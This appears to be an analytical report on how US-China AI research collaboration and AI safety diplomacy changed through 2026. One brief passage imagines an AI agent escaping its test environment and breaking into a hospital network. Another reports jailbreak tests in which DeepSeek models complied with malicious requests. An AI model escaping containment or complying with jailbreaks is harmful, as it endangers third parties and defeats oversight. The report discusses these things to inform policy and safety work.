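The share of China's papers with co-authors from any other country peaked in 2018 at 26.6%, or roughly 110,000 articles, according to Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*. By 2023 the share had dropped by 7.2 percentage points, but China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000 articles. That implies about 147,000 international papers in 2023, a third more than in 2018, although the number dipped in 2022.

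A falling share still matters because it means that an American reading a Chinese paper is less likely to know somebody who worked on it, and that a growing part of Chinese research takes place without American colleagues. But the share can fall even if existing partnerships continue. There is strong evidence that joint work in AI has not kept pace with AI research as a whole. The number of joint AI papers has probably fallen too, but this is less certain because the clearest decline in volume is in ASPI's data, which cover a much wider set of technologies.

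### Second jobs and missing addresses

A paper with only one author can count as joint research. If a computer scientist with posts in Ohio and Beijing lists both universities, many databases will count her paper as US-China work. If she gives up the Beijing post, or just stops listing it, her next paper will count as purely American even if she works with the same people.

The number of researchers who listed both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for *Nature* described in Scientific American. Kitajima and Okamura treat such researchers as a channel for passing knowledge between countries. Cooperation suffered if these researchers gave up their second jobs, but the statistics exaggerate the loss if they only stopped listing those jobs on their papers.

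Databases also define AI research differently. Digital Science, the company behind the report Ellis describes, counted 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 for the same year. A study of core AI papers could easily find a different trend in cooperation from one that includes every medical paper using an image classifier.

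Missing addresses also make the counts less reliable. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI publications from 2024, a jump it thinks probably reflects changes in the database. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points that year, possibly in part because of the missing addresses. A joint paper whose Chinese address is missing can look entirely American. Differences of a few percent from one year to the next, like those in 2021, are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

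Papers also appear months or years after the work begins. Data that run to the end of 2025 mostly describe projects that began before the accusations about distillation peaked. If scientists stopped proposing joint projects in 2026, the effect will show up in papers published in 2027 and later.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

AI research remains very international. An index for the first quarter of 2026 put collaboration between institutions in different countries at 29.9%, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026).

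According to Ellis, China was the main AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union in 2024. But when Gallo and colleagues allowed for the size of each country's research, they found that Britain and Germany had moved closer to the United States and away from China between 2000 and 2021. France, Italy and the Netherlands had moved closer to both. Poland had moved towards China and away from the United States.

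Public money for joint British-Chinese research has almost disappeared. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, spent £112 million on collaborative projects with China in 2016 and only £400,000 in 2022, according to The Strategist. Yet when ASPI measured the two countries' joint papers relative to their output, it found that collaboration had levelled off from 2021 but not clearly declined. British scientists may have found other funding, or the number of joint papers may fall later, since papers can appear years after a grant ends.

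Elsewhere in Europe, ASPI found that Italy's collaboration with China had grown steadily since the early 2010s, while Kan and Meghjani report that Dutch collaboration with China had declined. Gallo and colleagues found Dutch and Chinese AI researchers collaborating more closely, but their data end in 2021 and cover only AI.

China's state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that China was deepening its scientific cooperation with Europe, citing 25 years of data analysed by the company Clarivate. Scientific American reported that China's collaborations with countries other than the United States had also tapered off since 2020, though less sharply. Both accounts may be right, since one describes a long period and the other a recent change. Clarivate's researchers have also found that the United States "appears in decline as a research partner" in general, according to Chemistry World's *US influence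 on international research partnerships in decline*. Some of the fall in US-China work may therefore be part of this wider decline.

### Borrowed models and people who move

Researchers in China and the United States also use each other's work without writing papers together. WIRED found that Llama, a family of open models from the American company Meta, played an important part in 106 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with authors at Chinese institutions. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American organisations.

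The same analysis found the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers invented, in 292 papers from Chinese institutions. The number of papers that depend on it is probably far higher, because Llama and Qwen are also transformers. The search may have found mainly papers that discussed the design by name.

Qwen's models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). This total doesn't show how many American researchers rely on Qwen, because it is worldwide and one user or automated system can download a model many times. The NeurIPS papers are better evidence because their authors used Qwen in published research.

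Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, told WIRED that the American and Chinese AI industries were "inextricably enmeshed". Open models create a strong form of dependence, but their downloads can grow while direct exchange between researchers declines. An American team can build on years of Alibaba's engineering, and Alibaba can read what the team publishes. But the team may never speak to anyone at Alibaba, so it does not learn which experiments failed or why the engineers made a particular choice.

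Personal ties depend heavily on Chinese scientists who move to the United States. In 2025, 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI there for every one person who had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A spokesperson for NeurIPS told WIRED that students and their supervisors often keep working together long after the student leaves, so a Chinese graduate who takes a job in Shanghai may write papers with a former professor in California for years.

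More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. A study by the think tank Carnegie China found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States in 2025, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu says the study tracked researchers who wrote NeurIPS papers, so it describes a small elite.

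Even as Chinese scientists return to China, the share of leading AI researchers in the United States who graduated from Chinese universities has risen by four percentage points in three years, Huxiu reports. Many of them still have classmates and former teachers in China. The next group of doctoral students would be harder to replace, because their joint papers would mostly appear in the 2030s.

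## Did the accusations cause the decline, and what did it cost?

American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties probably reduced joint research and also harmed many people nobody had accused. The evidence is fairly strong for American science as a whole after 2018 but thin for AI. The main studies use data that end in 2023 or earlier, so they do not cover the effects of the distillation dispute or the other AI accusations of 2026.

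### Comparing two groups before and after

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because much else changed in the same years. Economists often deal with this by using a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that an event affected and in a similar group that it did not, then subtract one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general cut in research budgets.

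Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, applied this method to scientists and engineers in the United States. Those in the affected group had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013. Those in the comparison group had foreign co-authors, but none in China. After matching the groups on field, career stage, earlier funding and several other measures, the researchers had 6,926 scientists in the affected group and 13,685 in the comparison group. They treated 2019 as the first year of heightened tension because the China Initiative had begun in late 2018.

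The table shows each group's average federal funding per scientist per year. The figures are natural logarithms, which turn percentage changes into simple differences.

| Group | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had co-authors in China | 8.534 | 7.820 | −0.714 |
| Had foreign co-authors, but none in China | 8.608 | 8.159 | −0.449 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −0.265 |

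Funding fell in both groups, but it fell further among scientists with Chinese co-authors. The gap shrank to −0.193 on a log scale when the researchers adjusted for factors such as career length and number of papers. Scientists with Chinese co-authors therefore received about 17.5% less federal money a year than they would have if their funding had changed at the same rate as the comparison group's (e^−0.193 ≈ 0.825).

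This conclusion depends on the assumption that funding for the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tensions. The groups had received similar amounts before 2019, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

The 17.5% figure is less reliable than it looks because the calculation includes years in which a scientist had no grant, and logarithms give a drop to zero enormous weight. Suppose the researchers handled zeros in the usual way, by adding one dollar to every amount. A drop from $100,000 a year to nothing would then be a drop from about 11.5 to 0 on the logarithmic scale. Only 17 such losses per 1,000 scientists would produce the whole estimate, although average funding in dollars would fall by only a few percent. The study also found a much smaller drop in the number of federal grants. The study's results are therefore better evidence that these scientists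 lost funding than of how much they lost.

Some scientists stopped publishing altogether. At the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese co-authors were still active, compared with 95% of the others. Scientists counted as having stopped if they published nothing for three years in a row. People of Asian descent made up 56% of the group with Chinese co-authors but 64% of those in it who stopped. Departures were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Some of the computer scientists may have joined companies that publish little.

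### Who could escape by changing topic?

Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution was dropped, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Many other scientists changed research direction. Li, Ma and colleagues measured these shifts by comparing the journals scientists cited in new papers with those they had cited before.

Among scientists who changed topic, those with Chinese co-authors received about as much federal money as the comparison group. Those who stayed with their old subjects did worse. Changing topic helped senior scientists and people in fields where relatively few had stopped publishing, but it gave no clear protection to junior scientists or people of Asian descent. In fields with many departures, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who changed topic suffered even larger funding losses.

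Scientists were not assigned to new topics at random. Those who moved easily may also have been better at winning grants, so the new topic may not be what saved their funding. Papers outside a scientist's usual area also tended to attract fewer citations.

### Fear among people nobody had accused

Surveys give the most direct evidence of a chilling effect. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, around the end of the China Initiative. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

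Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Among those avoiding grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% feared that their Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion. The worry about forms was understandable, since most of the prosecutions of academics had concerned paperwork or statements to investigators. Faculty in engineering and computer science were especially likely to consider avoiding grants.

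The survey probably overstates the problem, because its respondents were not a random sample and frightened people had more reason to answer. Respondents also had fears unrelated to espionage investigations. Among those who felt unsafe, 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, nearly as many as the 67% who cited government investigations.

Xie and colleagues tracked scientists' actual returns to China, rather than their intentions to leave, using author addresses on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, annual returns among junior scientists had already reached four to five times their 2005–2010 level. By 2021, they had risen to five or six times that level, except in the life sciences. The increase began before the China Initiative, though the initiative may have sped it up.

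The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began its own investigations of undisclosed foreign support in 2018. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) looked for effects on other scientists. It compared 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

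After 2018, scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected, and those papers received about 10% fewer citations. Either the work had become less useful or other scientists had become less willing to cite it. The effect was similar at universities with and without publicly known investigations, so it evidently extended well beyond the people under suspicion.

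Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost completely closed a laboratory. Others could legally keep working with Chinese partners but felt they had to choose between them and American grants, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

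### Students who went elsewhere

Chinese doctoral students often link two laboratories. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to follow students in science and engineering. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enrol in American doctoral programmes than trends among other students would predict. Those who graduated from American universities became 4% less likely to take their first job there. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead, and enrolment at Chinese universities did not rise. The paper estimates that the United States lost about 5,760 doctoral students from China between 2016 and 2019.

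In one study, ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States published 8 to 11% less than expected and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The estimated fall in productivity was up to 6% in the study's first version (Fortune, 2024), so the estimate is sensitive to the researchers' methods.

Some of the affected people had no professional connection with China, so formal restrictions on China-linked research cannot easily explain the fall in their output. Output fell by about 5% even among researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America. Flynn and colleagues also obtained application records from two universities, one in a Republican-leaning state and one in a Democratic-leaning state. Applications from Chinese citizens fell by about a third, relative to others, at the first but not at the second, though two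 universities are too few to establish a national pattern.

### Chinese scientists who lost American partners

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. Relative to the second group, citations to the first group's work fell by about 6% after 2018, and the number of its papers in top journals fell by about 9%.

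These researchers found enough new partners outside the United States, but those partners had weaker publication records on average. The losses were greatest for the most productive Chinese scientists, for those in fields where American research dominated, and for those whose American partners had played leading roles.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the disruption, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 60,000. This rough estimate assumes that results for a heavily dependent group apply more widely. The loss was only about 4% of all Chinese papers.

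Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant fall in output among Chinese scientists who relied on American research. The two results are compatible, because the study identified these scientists by the papers they cited, not by the people they worked with. A scientist can keep reading American papers after an American partner withdraws. The study's data also end in 2019, too early to include many projects that failed after the China Initiative began.

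### What is known about computer scientists

Few studies separate computer science from other subjects, and fewer still separate AI. Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 leading American universities. Almost half had been faculty for seven years or less. Wang takes this as evidence that tensions had driven out mid-career and senior professors.

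The data describe one moment in 2024, without an earlier count or a comparison with professors of other backgrounds, so they do not establish that the accusations drove professors away. A department that hires quickly will have many recent arrivals even if nobody leaves. Nearly half of the professors appointed in 2024 worked on AI, which suggests that the AI boom was still drawing scientists of Chinese descent into American universities.

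Individual departures are hard to interpret too. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, left to lead an institute at Peking University. A widely shared article in China thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending him home. But Chinese universities were also offering returning scientists money, prestige and capable assistants, so his case does not show how much American policy contributed to the move.

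Li, Jin and colleagues, who compared branches of AI, blame political tensions for the shrinking share of international papers in machine learning between 2020 and 2024. They base this on the timing and on a weakening of US-China collaboration. Their explanation is plausible, but two trends that coincide may have separate causes.

### The pandemic, visas and Beijing's own choices

Covid-19 closed borders and laboratories soon after the China Initiative began. To test whether the pandemic could explain the decline, Wagner and Cai (*Changes in co-publication patterns*, 2022) compared China's joint papers with the United States to its joint papers with the European Union, including Britain. US-China papers fell from 2.71% of the world's publications in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. China's joint work with Europe kept growing, though more slowly.

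Covid probably made the decline worse, especially for American laboratories that relied on new students from China, but it cannot explain all of it. If the pandemic had been the main cause, the European partnership should have suffered as well. Jia and colleagues also found a decline in 2019, before the pandemic, and Flynn and colleagues' data end that year.

Wagner and Cai found that in computer science, the US-China share fell in 2021 while China's work with Europe increased, which fits a political explanation. But American work with Europe in the field had also been declining, so tension with China may not explain all of the change.

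Visa rules are harder to separate from the accusations, because governments often justified the rules by citing espionage. If a visa ban meant to stop technology theft keeps a student away, the accusation is an indirect cause. But visa refusals cannot explain the first signs of decline. Flynn and colleagues found no evidence that refusals of Chinese students jumped in 2016, and new limits on their visas came only in 2018.

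Changes in research funding could also make the accusations look more damaging than they were. If federal agencies moved money away from subjects in which Americans often worked with China, scientists with Chinese collaborators would have lost grants even if nobody distrusted them. Li, Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by matching scientists by field, but priorities can change within a field. They also could not tell whether scientists had stopped applying or reviewers had become less willing to fund them.

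China's policy changed too. Its Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020 included a separate programme for international science cooperation. The next two plans had no separate section on it, although the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that this does not mean cooperation had become unimportant. In 2020 Beijing stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. Aghion and colleagues' comparison largely controls for these changes, because both of their groups worked in China under the same national rules, but it would not control for any Chinese pressure aimed specifically at American partnerships.

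The hardest problem is that the studies measure many events at once, so none can show how much of the harm came from accusations of spying and how much from trade disputes, funding rules or racism. Flynn and colleagues study what they call a "bundled" treatment of policy, rhetoric and public hostility. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" as a label for all the restrictions on research with China that the Trump administration introduced in 2018.

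The best direct evidence that the accusations contributed to the decline is a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top American universities, which Aghion and colleagues cite. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. The accusations and the investigations that followed therefore caused some of the decline, though nobody can say how much.

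The accusations explain the longer trend in AI less well, because the shortfall that Gallo and colleagues measured was already growing before the China Initiative. Some of the shortfall must have other causes, such as research communities growing large enough for their members to find partners within them.

A better test of whether espionage accusations reduce collaboration may soon be possible, because MI5's alert of September 2026 named a single funder. Researchers could compare academics who had worked on that funder's projects with similar academics who had other Chinese partners, and see whose collaborations survived.

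### Are joint papers better, or just their authors?

If joint papers are unusually good, losing them does more harm than losing the same number of ordinary papers. In a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, which Li, Ma and colleagues cite, AlShebli and colleagues concluded that China and the United States "produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together". Impact in such studies usually means citations.

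But strong scientists find foreign partners more easily. In Jia and colleagues' data, before the NIH investigations affected anyone's output, the papers a scientist with Chinese co-authors published in a typical year received an average of 384 citations in total, compared with 114 for a scientist with other foreign co-authors. A comparison of their papers would therefore favour the first group even if working with China added nothing. Papers with authors in two countries may also attract more citations simply because more people know the authors.

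Aghion and colleagues provide better evidence by following the same Chinese scientists over time. They found that the loss of top-journal papers was about four times what the American co-authors' share of the work would predict. For example, when a Chinese scientist loses an American who was one of four authors, the loss seems to be about one whole paper rather than a quarter of one. Selection alone cannot easily explain this, since the study compares the same people before and after. But part of the loss may be temporary, because new teams need time to become productive.

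There is therefore good reason to think that collaboration has a real benefit in science generally. A benefit in AI is also likely, since Aghion and colleagues included computer science among 16 fields, but it is less certain because open models may make losing a foreign partner less harmful in AI than elsewhere.

### How much security did the United States gain?

Flynn and colleagues say the harm to science has to be weighed against national security, but neither they nor the other studies of funding, publications and students measure the security benefit. The results therefore show that the policies harmed science, but not whether the policies were a mistake.

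In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that there was "scant evidence" that the illegal activity the initiative uncovered justified the distress and expense, and that investigators had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. Thorp edits the *Science* family of journals, and the piece is an editorial that does not try to measure the initiative's benefit. Thorp also says little about deterrence. Deterred thefts leave no cases to count, and preventing one serious theft could be worth a great deal.

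Investigators did find undisclosed foreign support, which funders have good reason to know about. Some scientists may have declared their ties more carefully afterwards, which would make conflicts of interest easier to spot but would not show that anyone had prevented a theft.

Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, particularly recent work of the highest impact, while American scientists cited Chinese research about as often as before. The papers were public, so this change did not protect any secrets, and Chinese scientists could go back to reading them at any time. A security official might still count the change as a success if it meant China was learning less from America.

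The harm also reached far more people than the investigations did. Most of the 35,140 life scientists in Jia and colleagues' affected group were never under investigation, and officials rarely mean disease research when they talk about sensitive technology. Governments could avoid some of this harm while still investigating. Many scientists feared prosecution for a mistake on a form. A clear way to correct honest errors would give them one less reason to avoid federal grants or Chinese colleagues, and funders would still learn about the foreign ties.

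## What has happened to cooperation on AI safety?

On 1 November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, joined British, American and other ministers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. At Stanford two weeks earlier, Ken McCallum of MI5 and the other Five Eyes security chiefs had warned about Chinese spying. The British government thought it could warn companies about China and still ask Beijing to help manage AI's dangers, but some members of the governing party disagreed.

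### The guest list at Bletchley

Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody should expect it to keep its agreements. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

China took part in only some of the summit. On the first day it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks "are best addressed through international cooperation". The declaration was not binding and did not require anyone to share a model or a test result. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, discussed with AI companies how states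 could test new models before release.

The spying dispute does not seem to have had much effect on whether China signed later statements. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. It signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, while Britain and the United States refused. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

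### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called it "candid and constructive", and both sides wanted to continue, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. But Beijing objected to Washington's limits on chip exports, and Washington was worried about Chinese misuse of AI, which was partly why it had imposed those limits, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) points out.

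That November, in Peru, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say they also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House reported only the agreement on the decision itself and a general promise to develop military AI prudently. Under that wording, AI could still sort the radar warnings that a president sees before deciding. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

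The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026), a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. A change of president and a trade war probably explain much of the gap. The spying accusations explain it less well, because the talks resumed in the year when the accusations about AI were loudest.

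### Has the new dialogue met?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to want a wider discussion of safety and said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

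The AI talks took about four months to happen. On 20 September, officials discussed AI in New York during a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the discussion in a single sentence. Bessent proposed a system for the two sides to alert each other to AI incidents, and they left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American agencies had issued their advisory on distillation only twelve days earlier.

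Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he called for safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). The two governments still announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, in official texts quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". China called it an AI dialogue and said "in November", although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

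Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. China's commerce ministry called the September exchange the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, but that is true only if the Geneva talks are excluded. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet, and the spokesperson Mao Ning referred him to the department in charge, Wallstreetcn also reported. On 24 November Caixin still described the next round as due that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place.

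A person on the Chinese side told the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that the September talks were short and that negotiators left the details for November. The account listed three likely subjects for November. Officials would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. They would also discuss how to bring in other countries.

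### What an incident channel would have to do

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, has warned that a country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that can exploit software flaws, and the agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The hospital's engineers would see an intrusion from an American address. A quick message from Washington might keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

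However, sending the message would reveal to Beijing that a particular company has a model capable of the break-in and failed to contain it. Chinese officials would also have to believe a government that they have accused of hacking for years.

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in September. In mid-November they still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

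Bessent had larger plans for the dialogue, saying on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A smaller group had discussed a similar subject without China on the second day at Bletchley.

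### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He added that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These promises are quite different. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so some systems can fire without waiting for a person. The first promise seems to forbid that, while the second probably does not.

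China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is therefore weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which at least specified the decision it covered.

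Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its new chip rule for data centres abroad, which took effect on the day the presidents met. American experts disagree about whether such pressure helps. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on safety unless Washington combines narrow talks with "maximum pressure" on chips. Others think a safety dialogue would require looser controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

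The record so far does not clearly favour either camp. The dispute over chips took up part of the Geneva meeting, and negotiators made more progress in September 2026 after setting it aside. But Xi endorsed more communication about safety despite the new chip rule. If the November round did slip, the rule might be one reason, and the difficulty of agreeing on an agenda might be another.

### The scientists kept meeting

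Experts began discussing these problems before their governments did. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, launched a Track II project on AI and international security. According to Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, the project's members set up a working group on terminology and agreed on the meaning of 25 terms, but could not fully agree on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Bessent said in November that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and a treaty containing those words would need to define "autonomous".

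The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the last in July 2025. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems, including that none should copy or improve itself without human approval or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The scientists cannot enforce these limits, but their statements show officials what well-informed people in both countries can accept.

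Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley. China and other countries backed the second edition, published in February 2026. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to endorse this one, Bengio confirmed. Three months later, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, cited the report in arguing that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance.

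These contacts continued during the worst of the distillation dispute. In July 2026, Concordia AI held a safety forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, took part alongside Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua.

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a survey that asked experts on US-China relations and participants in Track II (unofficial) dialogues which subjects the two governments could usefully discuss. The US-China experts gave only two subjects a better-than-even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every subject, perhaps because they know their counterparts better or because pessimists are less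 likely to spend years in such talks.

Some arguments for dialogue could make the other side more suspicious. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but Chinese counter-intelligence officers could cite it as a reason to stop engineers from travelling abroad.

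### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. China had no obvious equivalent until February 2025, when Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the Western institutes. Its Chinese name uses "research network" instead of "association", which is more accurate because the organisation links existing universities, laboratories and government-backed research bodies. The Chinese name also puts "development" before "safety".

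A foreign institute can therefore find someone to talk to in China, but it may be less clear who can commit the Chinese government to anything. The association also doesn't belong to the main international network of safety institutes. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in November 2024, and its ten founding members included Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

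The Western institutes have since moved closer to national security. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include assessing foreign AI systems. That September the American centre tested DeepSeek's models and reported that the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This is useful safety research, and the centre could do it without DeepSeek's help because the models are free to download. But the centre had no Chinese partner in the work, which was partly meant to warn people against using the models.

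Chinese experts are wary of this kind of arrangement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants both countries to share testing methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States defines alone. Wagner and Lindblad also quote her warning that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on scientific exchange and open models.

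### A safety partner on the Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. The academy is a non-profit laboratory that the city and national governments helped set up in 2018. It develops large models, runs a platform for testing them and belongs to the new safety association. A year before the listing, it co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

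The department said the academy had helped to develop advanced AI for Chinese users with close ties to the military. The academy said that it was shocked and that the decision had no factual basis. The department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the dispute. The academy could do both safety research and work that interests an army.

The listing restricts exports to the academy but not contact with its scientists. Bengio and the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton spoke at the academy's annual conference in June 2025, less than three months after the listing.

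The restriction may still affect safety researchers more than others. It does not cover published software, but people who design safety tests often keep them private, because a developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it. An American group would probably need a licence to send unpublished testing software to the academy, although it could share the software freely once it was public and less useful. The Wire China's prediction that the listing would hinder joint safety work is therefore plausible, but there is no public record of how many projects ended or never started because of it.

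The American centre that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. If the American and Chinese governments exchange testing methods, the centre may need permission to work with an organisation that another part of the department has listed.

Other security measures affect safety work less directly. China's travel rules require an important engineer to get approval before attending a workshop in Venice. Anthropic's regional restrictions make it hard for Chinese scientists to check the safety of one of the leading models.

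### Joint safety papers

Data on joint safety papers are limited. Bucknall and colleagues rank China first among American safety researchers' foreign partners, but their ranking leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete, so it ends before the accusations became unusually public.

The ranking is also weak evidence of whether joint work was growing, because China could stay in first place while its joint papers with the United States declined, as long as Britain's declined too. A paper by an American, a Chinese and a British scientist counts once for China and once for Britain, so large international projects appear several times. No comparable series for later years seems to have been published by early December 2026.

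### Did safety work suffer less?

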